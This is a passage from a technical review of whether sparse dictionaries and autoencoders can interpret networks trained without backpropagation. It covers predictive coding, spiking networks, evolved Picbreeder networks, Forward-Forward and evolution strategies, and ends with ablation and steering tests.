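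These models are useful for studying whether settling changes what a dictionary finds, but they were trained with backpropagation, so they can't show whether the method works on networks trained without it. If an SAE worked well on NRGPT, that would be evidence about NRGPT's architecture, and the predictive-coding networks of Song and colleagues would still need to be tested separately.

### An experiment for predictive coding

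No recent study appears to have fitted an SAE to a predictive-coding network. The closest work builds sparse coding into the network, so it doesn't show what a dictionary would find in a network without built-in sparse coding. A first experiment would need only small networks and artificial data.

*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) is a good template for the training. It gave backpropagation and predictive coding the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order, and chose the best learning rate for each separately. Its networks were linear and learned a known linear map, so the new experiment would need nonlinear units and a task built from known sparse features, with more features than hidden units. Researchers should compare the two networks at equal task error as well as at the end of training, because a difference in their dictionaries might otherwise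 only mean that one network had learned more.

They would then fit SAEs of the same size and sparsity to the value units of both networks, with the outputs free and the activity normalised in the same way. An untrained copy and a random dictionary would serve as controls. Because the artificial features are known, they could count how many each dictionary recovers. To compare the two networks, they should check whether atoms are active for the same inputs, since the same feature can have different directions in different networks. The baseline for agreement between predictive coding and backpropagation would be the agreement between two backpropagation networks with different initial weights. A second set of dictionaries, fitted to error units with the correct answers supplied, would show whether error-unit atoms correspond to kinds of mistake.

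Repeating the experiment at several widths would test a prediction of Innocenti and colleagues' theory. If the theory applies to these networks, the two sets of features should become more alike as the networks get wider at a fixed depth. The number of features should grow with the width, because otherwise the wide networks could represent each feature with its own unit, without superposition. If the dictionaries still disagreed in wide networks whose updates were nearly identical, the SAEs would probably be the cause. The ten-layer image network that Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained would be a natural network to test next, because its accuracy is close to that of a network trained by backpropagation.

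## Spiking networks

A spiking network can do sparse coding itself, with its units serving as the entries of the code. Researchers can also study a spiking network as a learner, fitting a dictionary to its spikes to interpret them. They have long worked on the first use but have done almost no work on the second.

### The locally competitive algorithm

The locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, gives every atom its own unit. O'Neill and colleagues used the non-spiking form on GPT-2. Each unit has an internal potential u and an output z, and the potentials change according to

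change in u ∝ Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z

where z is u − λ for any unit whose potential is above the threshold λ, and zero for the rest. The first term is the drive, which is the overlap between the input and the unit's atom. The second is a leak that pulls the potential back towards zero, so that a unit left alone would settle at its drive. The third is inhibition. Every active unit subtracts its output, multiplied by the overlap between the two atoms, from the potentials of the others. Subtracting the identity matrix I stops a unit from inhibiting itself.

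For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input is (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. The drives are 1 and 0.6, so both potentials rise past the threshold at first. The first unit then settles at an output of 0.9, which inhibits the second by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The second unit's potential falls to 0.06, below the threshold, so the final code is (0.9, 0).

*A Generalized Spiking Locally Competitive Algorithm for Multiple Optimization Problems* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes how spikes can replace the graded outputs. Each unit adds up its input current minus λ, fires when the total reaches 1, and resets to 0. Each spike inhibits the overlapping units, and this inhibition decays exponentially. In the example, the first unit fires about nine times in ten units of time, while the second receives an average current of 0.06, less than λ, and stays silent. These firing rates match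 the graded code, and earlier work had proved that, in general, the rates converge to the best non-negative code.

This convergence takes time because a unit can only fire a whole number of spikes. After 1.5 units of time, the first unit has fired once, so its rate is 0.67 instead of 0.9.

Unlike a real neuron, the basic spiking unit has no leak and no pause after each spike. Du and colleagues extended the proof to any neuron model whose firing rate is a continuous function of its input. At each step, their method calculates the firing rate a unit should have and injects the current that produces it. Realistic neurons can therefore carry a sparse code, but much of the computation needed to find the code is done in calculating the current, so the proof is weaker evidence that a brain could find the code this way.

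### Learning the dictionary with spikes

The usual rule for updating an atom needs the reconstruction error, which depends on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse is unlikely to have access to all of that. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, avoided the problem with a network called SAILnet. Let nᵢ be the number of spikes that unit i fires in response to an image patch x. SAILnet has three rules:

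change in qᵢ ∝ nᵢ(x − nᵢqᵢ)
change in wᵢⱼ ∝ nᵢnⱼ − p²
change in θᵢ ∝ nᵢ − p

Here qᵢ holds unit i's input weights, wᵢⱼ is the inhibition between units i and j, θᵢ is unit i's firing threshold, and p is the target average number of spikes per patch. The first rule is Hebbian. The second strengthens inhibition between units that fire together more often than independent units would, and the third keeps each unit near its target rate. Each weight change depends only on the connection's current strength and the activity at its two ends, and each threshold change depends only on the unit's own firing.

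The usual, non-local rule would replace nᵢqᵢ in the first line with the whole reconstruction, n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …. If two units rarely fire for the same patch, the product of their spike counts is nearly always zero, so the other units' terms contribute little on average. The local rule is therefore a good approximation when firing is sparse and uncorrelated.

Zylberberg and colleagues trained 1,536 units on patches of 256 pixels. The network represented each patch with an average of 75 spikes, or about 0.05 per unit, and a weighted sum of the spike counts gave a recognisable but imperfect copy of the image. The receptive fields had the same range of shapes as those of simple cells in macaques, including small spots, long edges and the familiar striped patches. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, a 2019 study that also trained SAILnet on speech, called it the only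 known algorithm to produce this range of shapes with spiking neurons and local rules. According to *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, the network's activity can become less sparse as it learns, so a fall in sparseness as an animal develops is not strong evidence against sparse coding.

Another approach starts from the non-spiking algorithm and gradually makes it more spike-like. *Dictionary Learning with Accumulator Neurons* (Parpart, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) uses units that round their output to a multiple of a fixed "spike height" and carry the rounding error over to the next step. With a spike height of 1, a unit that should output 0.5 alternates between 0 and 1. Raising the spike height changes the output from nearly graded values to occasional spikes but keeps the average the same.

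Parpart and colleagues learned dictionaries of 3,840 atoms from small colour photographs, about five times as many atoms as input values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the reconstruction error was 0.0195 without spikes and 0.0779 with a spike height of 4. Smoothing the spiking code with a 100-millisecond filter cut its error to 0.0167. This is slightly better than the non-spiking version, possibly because more units were active (2.17% compared with 1.82%). Averaging had a much larger effect, since the same spikes gave an error more than four times as high without it.

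The learning rule looks Hebbian, but Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the whole procedure is not local, because the network needs matching weights in both directions and must keep every atom at a fixed length. They also report almost no loss in accuracy when classifying playing cards by suit from event camera recordings, which capture changes in brightness. That test had only 20 validation examples, so each mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

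### Sparse coding on Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 have many small cores that exchange spikes and do little work when nothing is firing. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) implements a convolutional version of the algorithm on Loihi 2. A convolutional dictionary uses the same small patterns at many positions in an image, so only nearby units need to inhibit one another. The researchers learned the dictionaries on ordinary hardware and used the chip only to find codes. The chip's spikes carried graded values, so the experiment did not test all-or-nothing spikes.

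Loihi 2 and a workstation graphics processor (GPU) each ran 1,000 steps per image in the comparison. The energy figures exclude what each device uses when idle.

| Patterns and image | λ | Time, Loihi 2 | Time, GPU | Energy, Loihi 2 | Energy, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, at every pixel of a 100×100 image | 0.15 | 5.55 s | 0.10 s | 3.46 J | 15.1 J |
| The same | 1.5 | 3.86 s | 0.10 s | 2.00 J | 15.5 J |
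| 3×3, at every second pixel of a full-size image | 0.15 | 0.20 s | 0.10 s | 0.50 J | 23.1 J |
| The same | 1.5 | 0.19 s | 0.10 s | 0.30 J | 26.5 J |

Loihi 2 was slower in every setting shown but used 4 to 89 times less energy. The amount of overlap between units probably explains much of the difference in speed. A unit can overlap with 1,295 others when there are 16 patterns of 5 by 5 pixels at every position, but with only 143 when the patterns are 3 by 3 and placed at every second position.

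The chip's reconstructions were often less accurate than the GPU's, although the gap tended to narrow with larger λ. Kasenbacher and colleagues suggest that the chip's low-precision arithmetic reduces accuracy more when many units are active, because rounding errors build up over the 1,000 steps. Patterns larger than 5 by 5 did not work reliably.

### What to record from a spiking network

In all of these systems, the dictionary describes images and the spiking units hold the code. An SAE fitted to SAILnet's spikes would probably just recover SAILnet's own units. A spiking network built for another purpose may have polysemantic units, and a dictionary could then help interpret it, but only after its activity is converted into vectors.

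There is no standard measure of a spiking network's activity to use for dictionary learning. *Ensembles of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) lists exact spike times, average firing rates and the variation in the intervals between spikes as quantities that might carry the information. *Equivalence of approximation by networks of single- and multi-spike neurons* (2026) adds the membrane potential, the voltage that builds up inside a unit before it fires, which engineers often use as a network's output.

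Other units usually receive only a unit's spikes, not its voltage, although the voltage is a graded number and so looks convenient for an SAE. In the two-atom example, the second unit keeps a potential of 0.06 although its output is zero. A dictionary fitted to potentials could treat this remainder as part of the representation, even though nothing downstream can respond to it. In a spiking unit, the voltage also drops to zero after each spike, so a snapshot can make a very active unit look inactive. Voltages are more useful for studying what makes a unit spike than for finding what it passes on.

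Spikes are not always sparse either. *Neuromorphic Speech Enhancement with Dual-Branch Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) examined 128 hidden units of a trained network on 824 speech recordings. On average, a unit fired in 37% of time steps, so about 47 of the 128 were active at once. In one recording, units ranged from never firing to firing at every step. A unit that always fires gives the next layer no information about the input, although its voltage may still vary.

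### Bin width and the order of spikes

Most methods count spikes in time bins, so the bin width determines which differences in spike timing are preserved. Suppose neuron A fires 10 milliseconds before neuron B for one input, and B fires first for another. If both spikes fall in the same 20-millisecond bin, both inputs give the counts (1, 1), and no dictionary of any size can distinguish them from those counts.

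Narrower bins are necessary here but not sufficient. With 10-millisecond bins, the first input gives (1, 0) followed by (0, 1), and the second gives the same two vectors in reverse. An SAE that received these as separate samples would find one atom for A and one for B, and nothing for the order. The two bins have to go into a single vector. If its entries are A early, A late, B early and B late, the inputs become

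A then B: (1, 0, 0, 1)
B then A: (0, 1, 1, 0)

These vectors are perpendicular, and a dictionary can give each its own atom.

Joining bins makes the vectors longer, so the dictionary needs more data. A hundred neurons with twenty bins each give 2,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. The dictionary may also need a separate atom for the same sequence at each possible starting time. Convolutional dictionaries avoid this by moving one pattern along the recording, as DUNL does with its kernels.

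Wide time bins are adequate if spike timing adds no information beyond spike counts. In SAILnet, units that fire more spikes also tend to fire their first spike sooner, so counts and first-spike times give much the same information. In an artificial network, researchers can test whether timing matters by shuffling spike times within each bin, keeping the counts fixed, and running the later layers on the result. If the output hardly changes, the network does not depend on timing finer than the bin width. In a brain, they can usually test only whether timing helps predict the stimulus or behaviour, which does not show that other neurons use it.

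### Squared error and spike counts

If spikes arrive independently at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count that averages 4 has a standard deviation of 2, and one that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a dictionary predicts 4 spikes for one neuron and 100 for another, and the recording contains 14 and 110. The first prediction is off by five standard deviations and the second by one, but the squared error is 100 in both cases. Busy neurons also add more noise to the total squared error, 25 times as much in this example, so the dictionary may use atoms to fit random fluctuations in busy neurons while missing real changes in quieter ones.

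A Poisson likelihood weighs the errors better. Up to a constant, the cost of predicting a given rate is

rate − count × log(rate)

Compared with a perfect prediction, the first error increases the loss by about 7.5 and the second by about 0.5. Because rates cannot be negative, atoms that add up to the rate directly cannot easily represent a feature that suppresses some neurons. If the atoms add up to the logarithm of the rate instead, they can easily represent suppression, but the effects of features present together multiply.

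Taking the square root of each spike count is a simpler remedy, since it makes the noise roughly equal for all but very low counts. But the contributions of different features then no longer add. If one feature produces 9 spikes and another produces 16, the square roots of those counts sum to 7, while the square root of the combined count of 25 is 5.

This problem is more serious for brains than for many artificial spiking networks. A deterministic network produces the same spikes whenever it receives the same input from the same starting state. A unit with constant input fires at regular intervals, so its spike count differs from the expected value by less than one, whatever its firing rate. Squared error may be adequate for such networks, and a Poisson model would assume noise that does not exist.

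Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, used the Poisson distribution in a different place. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. In their version the code consists of spike counts. Each unit has a usual rate r, which the model learns, and the encoder multiplies it by a factor δ that depends on the input. The model minimises the expected squared error of the reconstruction plus, for each unit,

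r(1 − δ + δ log δ)

This penalty is zero when the unit keeps its usual rate, r. It is 0.39r if the rate doubles, 14r if the rate rises tenfold, and r if the unit falls silent. If the usual rates are low, the code with the lowest penalty leaves most units nearly silent and raises the rates of a few.

The randomness of the counts adds a second pressure towards sparsity. With a linear decoder D and average rates z, the expected squared error is

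‖x − Dz‖² + Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

where dᵢ is the atom for unit i. The second term appears because each count's variance equals its rate. If every atom has length one, this term is just the sum of the rates, which is the penalty that ordinary sparse coding adds by hand.

On natural images, the model learned edge-like atoms like those of sparse coding. About 2% of its units were unused, compared with about 80% in versions with Gaussian or Laplace codes. Its codes were about as sparse as those from the locally competitive algorithm, but its reconstructions were much worse. When Vafaii and colleagues kept the dictionary but found the codes with the locally competitive algorithm, most of this gap disappeared, so the worse reconstructions were mainly due to the encoder.

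The model encodes its input as counts but still uses squared error to reconstruct that input. To fit recorded spikes, it would need to replace the squared error with a Poisson likelihood for the recording.

### Direct studies of spiking networks

No published study appears to have fitted an SAE or any other learned dictionary to a trained spiking network to interpret it. Most work on explaining these networks looks for the parts of the input that affected a decision. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, made maps of an image that highlight neurons firing in quick succession. Their method requires no gradients. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) also uses the network's weights. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, translated a small digit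 classifier into logic and used automated solvers to find pixels that explain its answer. Their method guarantees that an explanation includes no completely irrelevant pixels, but like the others it does not identify features inside the network.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) comes closer. It studies an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters that processes each image over four time steps and correctly sorts 72% of test images into 100 classes. For each neuron, the researchers found a group of neurons in the previous layer whose spikes correlated with its own more than expected by chance. A typical neuron rarely fired until about 16% of its group fired together, and its firing probability then rose steeply. Only about 8% of moments reached that level, and in the last layer these were the moments when a neuron's firing best matched its preferred class. Knowing which members of the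 group had fired added little to knowing how many had.

Part of this relationship is built in, because the researchers chose each group for its correlation with the neuron. As a control, they shuffled the weights within each layer. The overall pattern of correlations in the early and middle layers hardly changed, but the characteristic response curves disappeared and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. Correlations alone were therefore a poor sign of learning, as with SAEs on untrained language models.

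These groups differ from dictionary atoms because each describes the input to a single neuron, and the method does not separate features that share neurons. The network would still be a good test case for dictionary learning. Its last four layers have 8,192 neurons each, so at the reported average of 0.072 spikes per neuron per image, each layer would fire about 590 spikes per image. Researchers could fit one dictionary to the spike counts over all four time steps and another to the four steps joined together, then test whether the second finds anything that the first misses. The shuffled network would serve as a control.

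This type of network learns by backpropagation with a smoothed spike, the surrogate-gradient method that *Spiking Sequence Machines and Transformers* (2026) also describes. Even a clear success would therefore not show that dictionaries work on networks trained without gradients. To separate the effect of spikes from the effect of the learning rule, researchers would need to train the same architecture with a local rule and fit dictionaries to it in the same way.

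## Networks shaped by evolution or by local learning rules

To find out what a learning process contributes, researchers need networks that behave the same way but learned differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared three pairs of such networks. In each pair, one network had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, and the other had learned by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two networks in each pair produced nearly identical pictures, but their internal activity was very different.

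### The same picture from two networks

A Picbreeder network draws a picture one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns a colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything the network does. A hidden unit's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, called an activation map. The units apply various functions, including sine waves, which make repeating patterns, and bell curves, which can make the left and right sides match.

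Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then randomly changed connection strengths and occasionally added connections or units, so the networks, which started small, grew. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it.

Kumar and colleagues studied three evolved networks, which generate images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each one into an ordinary layered network that performed exactly the same computation. They then trained a network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in the image.

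In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct maps. The gradient-trained network had many more, most of them irregular patchworks of fine detail, and its maps became symmetric only at the output.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, changing another made it wink, and changing a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained skull network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The published examples are the best from both kinds of network, but the researchers also released the full set.

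Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, such as separate computations for the left and right sides of a skull. They call it entangled if properties that should vary independently affect one another, as when changing an apple's size also changes its stem. A unified, factored representation encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate.

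### What else differed between the networks

The experiment changed the goal as well as the optimiser. Gradient descent had a fixed target, while Picbreeder's users could select whatever images looked interesting. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, long before any of them looked like a skull.

| | Fixed target picture | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
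| Evolution | Larger networks than the Picbreeder originals | Unified, factored representations on Picbreeder |
| Gradient descent | Fractured, entangled representations | No established method |

The top-left result comes from a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images without human selection. Their networks had more units and connections than the originals, which is only indirect evidence of fracture. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the absence of a fixed target may matter more than using evolution instead of gradient descent.

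Human selection may also have favoured networks that still produce good images when their weights change. Every new generation on Picbreeder consisted of mutated networks, so a parent whose offspring produced incoherent images was less likely to have descendants. Changing weights one at a time therefore tests something close to what breeding selected for, whereas the gradient-trained networks were trained only to output the right colours.

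Wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network but trained new weights by gradient descent, and some of the resulting maps were symmetric. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed one of each pair of units with similar maps, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its maps clearer and more symmetric.

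Do and colleagues scored each network by changing every remaining weight in turn and using a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, so sparse wiring alone was not enough. The right depth also varied from picture to picture. Do and colleagues' networks had a fixed target and learned by gradient descent, so neither condition makes a fractured representation inevitable.

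Changing the training objective can have a similar effect. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw the butterfly while also making its activity easy for a second network to compress. The second network compressed each unit's map into two numbers, or a layer's activity at one pixel into four. Successful runs produced more regular maps than ordinary training did, but results varied with the random start. In a small language-model-style network learning modular division, the best version of the method reduced the median time to generalise from 98,000 training steps to 8,000.

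Three tiny networks that each draw one picture are also weak evidence about large models. The 2026 paper *Transformers learn factored representations* gives a reason to doubt that gradient descent generally entangles features. It describes how a transformer can represent independent parts of its predictions in perpendicular subspaces. For example, three independent parts that can each be in three states have 27 joint states in total, but a factored representation needs only six dimensions, two for each part.

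### Breeding by a vision-language model

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. In the main experiments, the models bred pictures for 2,000 sessions of 20 generations each. Their pictures were generally less varied and less refined than the ones people had bred, but one run produced a recognisable skull.

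The researchers changed each weight in this skull network and displayed the changes that altered the picture most. Most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, unlike those from Kumar and colleagues' gradient-trained network, but changing a weight never cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. This network therefore falls between the evolved and gradient-trained networks of the original study.

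This evidence comes from one network, whose skull was cruder than the original. Kumar and colleagues chose examples meant to show each network at its best, whereas Earle and colleagues chose the weights with the largest effects. That choice makes the skull's survival more impressive but could hide gentler changes to single features. The replication also does not remove human taste, because vision-language models learn from material that people made. The models were also instructed to evolve pictures of familiar objects, so the search was partly goal-directed.

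### Which network forgets more

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference affects later learning. They retrained each network on one part of its picture, such as the region around the skull's mouth, gradually shifting the training target to a changed version and then back to the original. After each of 30 cycles, they measured how much the rest of the picture had deteriorated.

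The evolved networks forgot less in all four main tests, which were opening the skull's mouth, removing the apple's stem, and changing the butterfly's shape or colours. In a fifth test, the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull. The X was unrelated to how the evolved network organised the picture, and both kinds of network forgot a lot.

The four main targets came from changing a single weight in the evolved networks, which could have given those networks an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley found that this weight was not among those that changed most when they retrained the skull. They also made two new targets with an image-editing model, and the evolved network again forgot less by a measure of the picture's meaning. Its advantage in pixel error took longer to appear because the eye sockets and other contours in its image shifted in the first few cycles. Other edited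 targets worked less well.

Further controls suggest that the representation, rather than evolution itself, reduces forgetting. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more. Lehman and Stanley also trained ordinary networks by gradient descent to treat pixels as similar when an evolved network did, and this reduced forgetting in three of the four tests. Networks trained by gradient descent can therefore acquire at least some of the useful structure when they have an example to copy.

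### What a sparse dictionary would find

None of these studies fitted a sparse dictionary to an evolved network or to one trained by local learning rules. Sheppard and colleagues used autoencoders, but these compress activity into a few numbers instead of a long list that is mostly zeros, and they shape the network during training instead of describing a finished one.

In the closest test, Kumar and colleagues checked whether the gradient-trained network had orderly features in directions other than its individual units. Combining units can reveal order that the units don't show individually. If one unit's map is s + t and another's is s − t, where s is symmetric and t is not, both maps look asymmetric, but their sum, 2s, is symmetric. Principal components analysis made the maps for the gradient-trained skull slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. Kumar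 and colleagues also changed weights along random directions, which still produced sensible variations of the evolved network's picture but not of the gradient-trained network's.

Random directions are a good test of whether a whole layer shares a property such as symmetry, because any mixture of symmetric maps is symmetric. They are less useful for testing whether separate features exist, because a random direction in a large layer overlaps only slightly with any particular feature and would mix it with many others. Sparse dictionaries are designed to find such features.

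Researchers could treat a layer's activity at each pixel as one vector, which gives 65,536 vectors for a 256-by-256-pixel picture, and then map where each atom is active. If every unit in the layer is symmetric, mirror-image pixels produce identical vectors and must receive the same code, so every atom's map would be symmetric whatever dictionary the researchers fitted. In a fractured layer, the left and right eyes could have separate atoms. The evolved skull is not perfectly symmetric, so its atoms' maps would probably be only approximately symmetric.

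However, a dictionary would miss much of what makes the evolved networks unusual. Changing one particular weight changes the width of the skull's mouth, but that width is the same at every pixel of the finished picture. Because it never varies in the recorded activity, no atom can represent it. Researchers would have to record the network at many settings of that weight for a dictionary to have any chance of finding mouth width.

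The activity is also unlikely to be sparse, because many units respond to some degree across most of the picture. Two coordinates determine each activity vector, so the vectors lie on a curved surface with at most two dimensions. A dictionary would approximate this surface with many small patches, and its atoms might correspond to regions such as the forehead or the background. A fractured network would probably need more atoms to reach the same reconstruction error, and researchers could test this by comparing it with an untrained copy.

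Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons result from fractured, entangled wiring. If so, evolved networks might need dictionaries less. But the earlier calculation with two features and one unit showed that sharing units is efficient for any learner with too few of them. NEAT could add units whenever they helped, so Picbreeder does not show whether evolved networks would share units when units are scarce.

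### Forward-Forward networks

The same question about goals and optimisers arises with local learning rules. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton proposed training each layer separately, without sending errors back from later layers. The network sees real examples, such as an image with its correct label written into it, and false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer computes its "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities:

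goodness = y₁² + y₂² + …

Learning raises goodness for real examples and lowers it for false ones. The network rescales each layer's activity to a fixed length before passing it on, so the next layer cannot simply rely on the previous layer's goodness.

Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, found that these networks developed small groups of active units specific to each category. Measuring goodness as the sum of squared activities may encourage this, because the same total activity gives a higher goodness when it is concentrated in fewer units. Four units with activity 1 have a goodness of 4, while a single unit with activity 4 has a goodness of 16.

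Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation did not typically form such sparse groups, but networks trained by backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective could. The objective therefore explains more of the sparsity than the local rule does. Similarly, the lack of a fixed target may explain more of the Picbreeder result than evolution does.

A dictionary fitted to a Forward-Forward layer might return roughly one atom per category. These atoms would be easy to interpret but would add little to what researchers could learn by looking at the groups of units directly. Because the label is part of the input, an atom that appears to represent the digit 7 might also be responding to the label and not to the digit's shape. Researchers could check this by showing the same images with neutral or mismatched labels.

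### Hebbian rules and feedback alignment

The same local rule can produce different features in different networks. In a single linear unit with inputs centred on zero, Oja's rule finds the first principal component. SAILnet, the spiking network described earlier, uses a version of this rule for its input weights but learns localised edge detectors, because its units also have thresholds and inhibit one another. If we know only that a network's learning rule is Hebbian, we can therefore predict little about what a dictionary would find unless we also know how the units compete.

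Feedback alignment is closer to backpropagation because it also sends errors backward, but through fixed random connections instead of copies of the forward ones. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) compares it mathematically with gradient descent, an error-driven Hebbian rule and other rules in infinitely wide networks. How much the features change depends on the rule and on the scale of the network's weights and outputs. In the lazy regime, the hidden features barely change from their random starting point under any of these rules. A dictionary learned in that regime would mostly describe an untrained network, as it would for an echo state network.

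In the rich regime, where features change, different learning rules can produce different features. With feedback alignment, features changed more when the forward and backward connections started out less similar. A comparison of dictionaries should therefore measure how far each network has moved from its initial state. Otherwise, two rules might seem to agree only because neither changed the features much.

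In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested whether different learning rules leave recognisable traces. They trained many networks with feedback alignment, a related rule and two standard gradient-descent optimisers, and recorded summary statistics of the weights and activity during training. Simple classifiers could identify the rule from these statistics, even for types of network absent from the classifiers' training data. Activity statistics were more reliable than weight statistics when the researchers added noise or sampled only some of the units.

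Two networks can differ in such statistics and still have the same features. If one network's activity is twice as strong as another's, its variance is four times as high, but a dictionary would find the same directions in both. The experiment proposed earlier for predictive coding, which compares the dictionaries themselves, would also suit these rules.

### Evolution strategies for language models

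Researchers now also use evolution strategies to fine-tune language models that backpropagation has already trained. If a step tries N random changes to the weights, ε₁ to ε_N, the weights move in proportion to the score-weighted average

(R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N)/N

where R is each model's score, usually measured relative to the average. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters while trying only 30 changes per step.

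With so few trials, most of each step is random. If the score changed linearly with the weights, the cosine between the step and the true gradient would be about √(N/(N + p)), where N is the number of trials and p is the number of parameters. For 30 trials and a billion parameters, this is about 0.0002. The method can still work because most random directions hardly affect the score, while the small part of each step that follows the gradient adds up over many steps.

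The random part could still affect other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* found that evolution strategies nearly matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on mathematics and reasoning but caused much more forgetting. Evolution strategies also changed more of the weights, and by far larger amounts. These results do not show which features changed.

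A small random change to a layer's weights need not destroy its features. As with the random weight matrices discussed earlier, changing the weights from W to W + ΔW keeps the code of a sparse input the same before any nonlinear step and only moves each atom slightly, from Wd to Wd + ΔWd. A dictionary fitted before fine-tuning should therefore still work if these shifts are small, but it would gradually become less accurate as they built up over many layers and steps.

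Researchers could test this by applying the old dictionary to the fine-tuned model, then doing the same with a model fine-tuned by gradient descent to the same score. Random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from noise alone. Even if the dictionary kept working, it would mostly describe features the model had learned by backpropagation. The small recurrent language model pretrained with an evolution strategy would be a better test of whether evolution produces features that a dictionary can find.

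## Testing whether a recovered feature does any work

A dictionary can reconstruct a system's activity accurately even if some of its atoms have no effect on what the system does. Suppose a layer has two neurons that are occasionally active and have equal variance, and the next layer receives input only from the first. A good dictionary has one atom for each neuron. Dropping the second atom would lose half the variance but would not change the system's output.

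Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information a system represents from the information it uses. Their example is human vision, where researchers can decode an image's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the image. To find out which atoms the system uses, researchers have to change the activity and observe the effect.

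### Adding and removing a direction in a language model

In a language model, researchers change a layer's activity partway through a run and let the later layers continue from there. If an atom has direction d and current strength z, the two standard changes to the activity x are

ablation: x becomes x − zd
steering: x becomes x + αd

Ablation removes the atom's contribution, and steering adds the atom at a chosen strength α. Both keep the part of the activity that the dictionary does not reconstruct, so reconstruction error does not affect the result.

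The atom's label implies what ablation and steering should do. If the label is "French text", ablating the atom should make the model worse at predicting French words but not German ones, and steering with it should make French words more likely in an English passage. Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so the test also needs a random direction of the same length as a control.

If ablation has no effect, the atom may still have been in use. Hu and colleagues point out that later components partly make up for the loss when researchers ablate attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The amount of this self-repair varies between inputs.

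A successful test leaves open what the atom does and whether d is the right direction. The "French" atom might represent the language of the text so far, or it might directly promote French words in the output. A question written in French that asks for an answer in English would help distinguish these, because ablation should impair the model's processing of the question only if the atom represents the language of the text. As for direction, an atom with a cosine of 0.6 to the true feature has about 60% of the feature's effect for small changes, and a larger α can produce the full effect. Researchers therefore need to measure side effects as well as the predicted effect.

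### Writing a pattern into a mouse's cortex

An experimenter can change x in an artificial network by editing a list of numbers, but changing it in a brain requires making particular cells fire. Holographic stimulation does this in neurons given two added genes, one that makes them respond to light and one that makes them fluoresce when active. A laser shaped into a hologram stimulates dozens of chosen cells at once, while a second laser reads the activity of the cells around them.

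Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, trained mice to lick for water when they saw stripes of one orientation and not to lick for the other. They identified neurons in primary visual cortex that preferred each orientation, about 40 per group, and stimulated one group or the other with no stripes on the screen. Trained mice responded correctly on 89% of these trials, compared with 91% for real stripes. Stimulating about 20 neurons was enough for high performance. The stimulation also activated other neurons with the same preference, and a classifier trained only on responses to real stripes could identify the stimulated group from the activity of unstimulated neurons.

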